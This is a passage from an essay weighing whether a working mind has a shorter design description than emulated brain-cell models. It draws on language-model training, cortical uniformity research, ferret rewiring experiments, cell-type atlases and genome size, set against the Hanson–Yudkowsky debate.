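Hanson has two good answers to this. The first is that some of the design of the human mind may be in the training text, so the code looks short because it doesn't have to supply that part. People wrote the text using brains that already had whatever design human thought requires. A model can learn from a page of legal reasoning which facts mattered to the lawyer and in what order to consider them, and it can copy that pattern without having the machinery that first produced it.

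By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and Llama 3.1 trained on about a hundred thousand times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a child also learns a lot through other senses, but a design that could learn as much as a child from as few words might have to be longer than today's training code. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can sometimes learn without human examples, but only where a computer can check who won.

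The second answer is that companies do much more than run a short program on raw text. They filter the text, write examples of good answers, pay people to compare the model's replies, and build practice problems with automatic checks. To turn GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions, OpenAI started with about 13,000 prompts and written answers. At 2 kilobytes each, these would take 26 megabytes, about as much as the cell models. Companies train newer models on far more material. A set of 100,000 problems, each with 5 kilobytes of instructions and checks, would take 500 megabytes and put *b* well above *c*.

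Whether this material counts as part of a model's design depends on what it does. Problems that only give the model more practice are like a child's school textbooks, which nobody would count as part of the design of a brain. But if a model can't do a kind of work until engineers build problems for it, the engineers are supplying part of the design, one task at a time, much as Hanson expected. One test is whether a model trained on some kinds of work gets better at others that nobody prepared it for. Language models often do, especially at tasks that resemble their training, but companies still find it worthwhile to build new problems for each profession they want to serve. The material seems to provide both practice and design, and nobody outside the companies can say in what proportion.

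Small technical improvements add less to the length of a design's description. If a leading model depended on 1,000 tricks and each took a kilobyte to describe, they would add only a megabyte. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes, and some people have taken this as support for Hanson. It does suggest that progress comes in small steps, but a design can need far more than one or two insights and still have a shorter description than the cell models.

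The same standard has to apply to cells. Without the parameters that a computer can fit to recordings, the cell models might also take well under a megabyte. So if we count everything in the trained systems except particular facts and memories, Hanson is probably right by a wide margin. If we count only what people have to work out for themselves, both lengths are small and so uncertain that it is hard to say which is smaller. The second way of counting is closer to what Hanson meant, since he wanted to know which problem would be easier for people to solve.

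### What the two sides have said since

Yudkowsky has said that reality was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed to generalise, and by how quickly they improved with more computing power. He had expected that an AI would need to improve itself before it could progress so quickly.

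This is a fair claim about architecture, but Yudkowsky had not predicted how important computing power would be. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says this importance is what was surprising under Yudkowsky's models. Hanson had said in 2011 that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that the powers of future AI would come mainly from content and computing. That describes language models rather well, but Hanson underestimated how much of the content a single simple method could learn.

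Hanson still thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely, and he discussed his reasons with Richard Hanania in the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023). He starts from a very low probability because nothing like it has happened before, and argues that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly. These reasons concern the speed of change and who controls it, so they could all be right even if the design of a mind can be described briefly.

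### Whether the faster route is the simpler one

AI has advanced faster than emulation, which still has no validated model of any whole brain. This doesn't show that minds are easier to substitute for than cells, because the two fields have had very different resources. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing. The BRAIN Initiative, the main American programme for new ways to study the brain, has never had an annual budget of a billion dollars, and only a small part of its work bears on emulation.

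AI researchers also had better data. People had already put trillions of words on the internet, and anyone could copy them cheaply. Nobody has a comparable collection of recordings from neurons, and each new recording requires surgery, a microscope or both. Trial and error is also much faster in AI research, as Smigrodzki pointed out.

Hanson described a further disadvantage of emulation in the 2011 debate. An emulation that is almost right doesn't work, so it is worth almost nothing and can't be sold until it does. A language model that is right most of the time is already useful, so AI companies can sell each imperfect version and spend the money on the next one.

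AI's lead is therefore weak evidence about complexity. Suppose AI had a 95 per cent chance of being this far ahead if the design of a mind is shorter than the cell models and, because of the money and the data, still an 80 per cent chance if it is longer. Someone who began undecided should then raise the probability that the design is shorter from 50 to only about 54 per cent. The length of the training code is much better evidence, because anyone can measure it and it doesn't depend on how much money was spent finding the code.

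## Whether the brain has one learning method or many special parts

The human brain is a working mind, so the shortest design for a mind can't be longer than the brain's own design. That design describes what the brain's parts do, but not what the brain has learned. If the brain mostly repeats one simple learning method, *b* is small and Hanson may well lose his bet. Many special parts would help his case less than one might expect, because engineers could still find a shorter design than evolution did.

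Most of the argument concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which neuroscientists usually call the cortex. People need it for seeing, planning, speaking and much else that ordinary AI tries to copy.

### One circuit, repeated

The cortex is a few millimetres thick and looks much the same all over, with up to six layers of cells in a similar order. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it also works the same way all over, an idea now known as cortical uniformity. He thought it consisted of a small local circuit repeated an enormous number of times, and that a region handles vision or movement only because of what it connects to. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. If he was right, anyone who worked out what the circuit does in one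 place would understand most of what it does everywhere.

The anatomy fits the idea of a single learning method fairly well. Douglas and Martin (2004), in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, report the same basic arrangement of excitatory neurons in every region studied for it. But two regions with the same layout could still follow different learning rules, which a microscope wouldn't reveal. Mountcastle's later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), is more cautious than his original proposal. It says that circuits within one large division of the cortex share a basic design, while those in different divisions may vary in their cells, connections and way of processing signals.

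### Ferrets with rewired brains

The most famous evidence for uniformity comes from surgery on newborn ferrets. Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay with separate parts for sight and sound. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that surgeons cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus and damaged one of the places where fibres from the eye normally end. Some of the eye's growing fibres then connected to the auditory thalamus instead. The auditory thalamus passed their signals on to the auditory cortex, which the surgeons had not operated on.

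When the rewired ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Auditory cortex normally arranges sounds by pitch, along a single dimension. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the auditory cortex of these ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of visual space.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for a more specific feature of visual cortex. Many cells there respond best to edges at one particular angle, and neighbouring cells prefer similar angles, forming an orderly map. The researchers compared this map in four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective about angles as cells in normal visual cortex, but their map was cruder. Pinwheels, the points around which the preferred angles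 turn like spokes, were about a quarter as dense (1.1 per square millimetre against 4.5). The pattern of long-range connections inside the rewired cortex was between those usual in auditory and visual cortex.

The ferrets could also use these signals. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reviews an experiment in which researchers taught rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets treated lights as lights even when they had to rely on the rewired pathway. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals became much worse at detecting lights on that side but could still detect sounds.

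Makin and Krakauer don't think this shows that cortex can take on any job. Detecting a light is a simple task that doesn't need a map of angles, so nobody knows whether the map helped the ferrets. Auditory and visual cortex were also similar to begin with. It is still unclear whether the same thing would happen if visual signals went to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that people need for planning. The original researchers themselves proposed only that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get.

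Hanson's critics can accept that explanation. If visual and auditory cortex perform the same operations, a design for a mind has to describe them only once, whether or not the tissue can later change function. But the experiment covers only sensory areas, and most of the abilities that distinguish humans from ferrets depend on other parts of the brain.

Strokes around the time of birth are a less artificial test, and the results are less favourable to the idea that the cortex is uniform. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have these strokes develop lifelong disabilities. They should recover well if one patch of cortex could easily do the work of another. Some children who lose the language areas on the left side of the brain learn to speak normally using the matching areas on the right, but those areas already handle some language in most people, so language isn't an entirely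 new function for them.

### Uniform parts and complex programs

One commenter on Hanson's post about brains and cells replied to the argument from uniformity by comparing the brain to a computer. A computer's memory addresses are all alike and can hold anything, but the computer does nothing useful until somebody writes software for it. The brain might similarly have uniform neurons and a complicated program spread across them.

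The reply is correct, because we can infer very little about the program's length from uniform hardware. But *b* excludes what a brain learns, so the reply supports Hanson only if much of the program exists before learning begins.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The signals from these parts are at first no more useful than chance, like those of a neural network with random weights. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it that helps to select actions, make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum another 10. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is useful before it has learned anything.

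Byrnes's next post, *Two subsystems*, calls these the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. One function of the second is to train the first. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of young squirrels and beavers. Their cortex probably learns in much the same way, but a squirrel's inborn circuits may draw its attention to acorns, and a beaver's may reward it for picking up sticks. Each animal then learns the skills it needs.

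Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex starts out useless, something else has to produce whatever newborns can do, and there is some evidence that the brainstem does. He admits that this is hard to test. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether babies imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because babies also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Tests on older babies are hard to interpret too, because a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn and may have learned the ability being tested.

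Byrnes also points to granule cells, very small neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations. He thinks the mixing is random at a small scale, partly because genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a similar structure. If so, no cell further along could have a built-in interpretation of the mixed signals, and it would have to learn one. This is a good argument where the mixing is random, but Byrnes infers the randomness in mammals from flies and from general reasoning.

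Even if Byrnes is right about all of this, learning from scratch doesn't imply a short design. He says that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning methods in 50,000 places would still count as learning from scratch. His theory gives a small *b* only if the learning method is also uniform across the cortex, which he believes it largely is. He thinks regions differ mainly in what they connect to and in settings such as how fast they learn.

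These settings might not take much space. One map of the human cortex divides it into 180 areas. A list with one 16-bit number for each possible connection from one area to another has 180 × 180 = 32,400 entries and takes 65 kilobytes. If each area also needs 1,000 settings of its own, they take another 360 kilobytes. With a learning method as short as the code for a small language model, the total is less than half a megabyte, compared with the 25 to 38 megabytes that the cell models might take. The real number of settings could be much higher, but it would have to be about sixty times higher for the total to reach 25 megabytes.

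### Why a worm might be harder than a person

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes wrote that the main principles of human intelligence would be dramatically easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can.)

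Byrnes starts from circuits like Thompson's, which used physical side effects that no designer intended. He expects every neuron to have dozens of these side effects, and evolution to have found uses for some of them. For example, he writes that a dendrite acts as a spring if you tug on it. A quirk of a worm's neuron might be an accident, or it might help the worm in a situation that comes up once every five generations, and he sees no practical way to find out which. Human intelligence is an easier target because researchers know what they are looking for, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent new technology. They can ignore any part of the brain's biology that doesn't contribute to those abilities.

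After a reader objected that this compares two different things, Byrnes clarified that he was comparing one recognisable set of human abilities with *everything* a worm's nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce. He agrees that the worm is easier when like is compared with like. The clarified claim is much less surprising, and it doesn't imply that modelling a worm's neurons is harder than designing a human mind.

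Another reader noticed that this resembles Hanson's argument about decoupling. Both men think people can copy what a piece of biology usefully does without copying how it does it. Byrnes's example is the lobster's stomach rhythm, because researchers still argue about how the circuit produces it, but he could write a line of code that produces a rhythm. He thinks the same is true of any useful circuit in the brain, because a circuit is useful only if it exploits some regularity in the world, and people can understand that regularity.

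Hanson and Byrnes reach opposite conclusions because they apply this idea to different things. Hanson would copy the function of each cell and let the scan supply the arrangement. Byrnes would copy the function of the whole cortex without modelling any cells, so the number of side effects a neuron has doesn't matter for his approach. It does matter for emulation, because other neurons in the same brain may depend on those side effects. If Byrnes is right about both neurons and the cortex, *c* is larger and *b* is smaller than Hanson thinks.

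Byrnes doesn't measure either one. Most neurons probably do have odd side effects, but a substitute worker needs only those that matter for work, and the models of single neurons described earlier got most spikes right without including any exotic side effects. Byrnes is also much less sure that inborn circuits have short explanations. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would keep it, but nobody could briefly explain what it computes or why. If human work depends on many such instincts, a design for a mind might have to list them one at a time.

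### Ten kinds of computation

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, thinks the cortex itself is more varied than this. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) note that nearly forty years of research had produced no agreement on whether a single standard circuit exists. They suggest that the cortex contains many different building blocks, each doing one elementary kind of computation. Marcus compared this to an FPGA, the type of chip that Thompson used. According to a passage quoted in *The Computational Brain?* (2015), the chip's blocks start out alike, but one might do arithmetic and another might look things up in a table.

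The list of questions and answers that accompanied the article, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, describes some differences between areas:

- Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit, as those in the main visual area.
- In the main visual area, about three-quarters of inhibitory neurons belong to one chemical class. In the prefrontal cortex a different class is the most common.
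- Local connections in motor cortex mostly run from upper layers to lower ones, while sensory areas have strong connections in the other direction.
- Most excitatory synapses in the cortex get weaker when they fire repeatedly. Some in frontal areas get stronger, which may help to keep activity going after the stimulus has gone.

People who think the brain has one learning method can describe most of these differences as different settings of that method. A cell with 23 times as many spines might do the same thing with more inputs. The reversed connections are harder to explain this way, because changing the order in which layers pass on signals seems more like a change in design.

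Marcus and colleagues also list ten computations that they think the cortex performs. Byrnes went through the list in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020) and argued that one common method could do all of them by building small predictive models, combining them into larger ones and keeping those that predict well. The table shows five of the ten computations.

| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues put it | Byrnes's answer |
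|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually, in any area |
| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex) | The basal ganglia favour whichever pattern promises the most reward |
| Gain control, which keeps responses within a useful range | Many areas | Part of the common method |
| Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | Every area learns sequences |
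| Variable binding, such as making "dog" the subject of a sentence | Higher areas, some with the basal ganglia | Small models snap together into larger ones |

Neither side has much evidence. Marcus and colleagues call their table a preliminary guess. Byrnes says at several points that he hasn't looked into the matter, and he later added a warning that his post contains mistakes. He has a better argument now that language models do several of the jobs on the list with a single learning method, though this doesn't show that the cortex works the same way.

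The bigger problem for Hanson is that ten computations would not need much code. Suppose each needed 300 kilobytes, ten times as much as it takes to train a small language model. All ten would come to 3 megabytes, well below the 25 megabytes estimated for the cell models. The cortex would need more than eighty such computations to reach that estimate. So Hanson could be wrong even if Marcus and colleagues are right that the cortex is diverse.

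### Cell types and instincts

Since 2023 researchers have had a much better idea of how varied brain cells are. They can measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells and have a computer sort the cells into groups. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues did this with more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the human brain. They found 461 clusters, which divide into 3,313 subclusters. A mouse atlas by Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute has 5,322 clusters. The two groups sampled the brain differently and made their own choices about how finely to divide the cells, so the higher number for mice doesn't mean that mice have more complicated brains.

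Both atlases support using about 3,000 types in the estimates of *c*. That figure could still be too high, because cells with different active genes may handle signals in the same way and share a model, or too low, because cells in the same cluster may need different parameters.

Most of this variety is outside the cortex. In another mouse atlas from 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, according to the essay in Asterisk. Neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were also especially varied in the human atlas. Byrnes's theory predicts roughly this pattern, because a region that learns from scratch can reuse the same few kinds of cell, while a region full of inborn circuits needs a different set of cells for each one.

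The evidence from within the cortex is mixed. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute compared two distant areas of mouse cortex, one for vision and one for planning movements, and sorted the cells into 133 types. Nearly all the inhibitory types appeared in both areas, but most of the excitatory types appeared in only one. So the areas aren't identical, although nobody knows whether the different excitatory cells learn by different rules or only send their signals to different places.

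Inborn behaviour is the other sign that the brain's design is long. A foal can walk within hours of birth. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Circuits in the hypothalamus make a mouse more aggressive after it has won several fights, and increase a rat's appetite for salt after repeated shortages. One reader of Byrnes's 2020 post guessed that a rat has hundreds or thousands of finely tuned behaviours, and concluded that rat intelligence is harder to build than whatever human intelligence adds to it.

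If there were 1,000 such behaviours and each took 10 kilobytes to describe, they would add 10 megabytes to the brain's design. That is much longer than the illustrative design for the cortex, and it would bring the total closer to *c*. This is the strongest biological argument for Hanson's view, but it depends on there being many such behaviours, each with a fairly long description.

But a substitute worker would not need most of them. An accountant doesn't have to flee from hawks or crave salt. The instincts that matter most for work are probably the social ones, such as wanting approval or noticing that someone is upset, and Hanson thinks an advanced society would still need these. Byrnes thinks people could build AGI without understanding them, though he would like to understand them to make it safe. Language models have picked up a good deal of social behaviour from text, so an AI may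 be able to learn the social instincts that people are born with. But an emulation would have to include the brainstem and hypothalamus, because the rest of the copied brain relies on their signals. The variety of cell types in those regions therefore adds to *c*, whether or not it adds to *b*.

### The size of the genome

The genome seems to offer a way to estimate how much information the brain's design contains without understanding the design. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to store, so the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil treated this as an upper limit on the information in the brain's design. In a 2010 talk, he said that removing redundancy would shrink the genome to about 50 megabytes, and that about half of this described the brain. He equated the remaining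 25 megabytes to a million lines of code.

Compression alone probably cannot reduce the genome to Kurzweil's 50 megabytes, because lossless programs shrink human DNA by only about a fifth. But a lot of DNA seems to do nothing. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8.2 per cent of the human genome, which would take 64 megabytes. Kurzweil's figure may therefore be roughly right if the useless DNA is dropped instead of compressed.

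The biologist PZ Myers replied on his blog that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. He said the genome contains a set of molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not a design for a brain. A brain develops because cells divide, move, signal each other and respond to their surroundings, and biologists understand only a small fraction of this. No one could learn how to build a brain just by reading the genome. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome, and had used the genome only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains.

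They were arguing about two different things. Kurzweil's ceiling is nearly right as an estimate of description length. A program could in principle contain the genome, a description of a fertilised egg and the laws of physics, and grow a simulated brain from them. Describing the egg adds some length, but much of the egg is machinery that the mother built from a very similar genome. The womb supplies food, oxygen and hormones, but nobody has suggested that it also supplies megabytes of instructions about wiring. Chance affects the details too, and a program can use random numbers for those.

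Myers was right that this program would be no use to an engineer. Like the general predictors that Legg studied, it would be short but hopelessly slow, because it would have to simulate the chemistry of trillions of cells over years of simulated time. A program that people could run might have to be much longer. AlphaFold, for example, needed 93 million parameters to predict protein structures that a few pages of physics already determine. If every stage of development needed a similar shortcut, a usable description of the brain's design could be far longer than the genome.

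The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different conclusion from the same figure in 2019. He thinks animals depend on inborn wiring far more than AI researchers tend to assume, but the human genome is about a million times too small to list a brain's wiring synapse by synapse. The genome therefore has to encode inborn knowledge as a small set of rules that produce a lot of wiring, a constraint he calls the genomic bottleneck. He and his colleagues have since tried this with artificial networks, using a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one. The larger network often performed nearly as well as a trained network before any training of its own.

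The human genome holds far less information per neuron than the worm's. *C. elegans* has a genome of about 100 million base pairs, or 25 megabytes. That is about 80 kilobytes for each of its 302 neurons, easily enough for separate instructions for every cell. The human genome has less than a tenth of a bit per neuron, so nearly all human neurons have to share their instructions with many others. This makes Byrnes's comparison with the worm look more sensible, and it is a better argument for repeated rules than the appearance of the cortex. It still doesn't require just one rule, since 64 megabytes has room for thousands.

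### One genome for cells and wiring

The size of the genome rules out some of the largest estimates of how complex brain cells are. Using deep networks like those that imitate a pyramidal neuron to describe every cell type would take 60 gigabytes, nearly eighty times the size of the genome. The genome specifies these cells, so describing them can't require that much information. For the same reason, the hundreds of gigabytes in a language model's weights can't correspond to anything inborn in people.

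But if Kurzweil is right that the brain's design fits in 25 megabytes, that has to cover the brain's cells as well as their arrangement. The earlier estimate for the cell models alone had 25 megabytes as its low end, which suggests that the estimate is too high. It gave each of 3,000 cell types its own full set of parameters, whereas real cells share a common stock of channels, receptors and enzymes. Suppose the stock has 500 components with four 16-bit parameters each. Describing it takes 4 kilobytes. If each cell type then needs one byte per component to specify how much of it to use, all the types together take 1.5 megabytes. Sharing components makes *c* smaller, just as sharing makes a design for many tasks smaller.

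So the genome limits both lengths but doesn't show which is greater. To find the difference, we would have to divide the genome into instructions for what each cell does with its signals and instructions for where each cell goes and what it connects to, but many genes would belong in both groups. The genes for neurexins, for example, produce proteins that help synapses form, and Marcus and colleagues note that different versions of these proteins also affect the receptors on the other side of the synapse.
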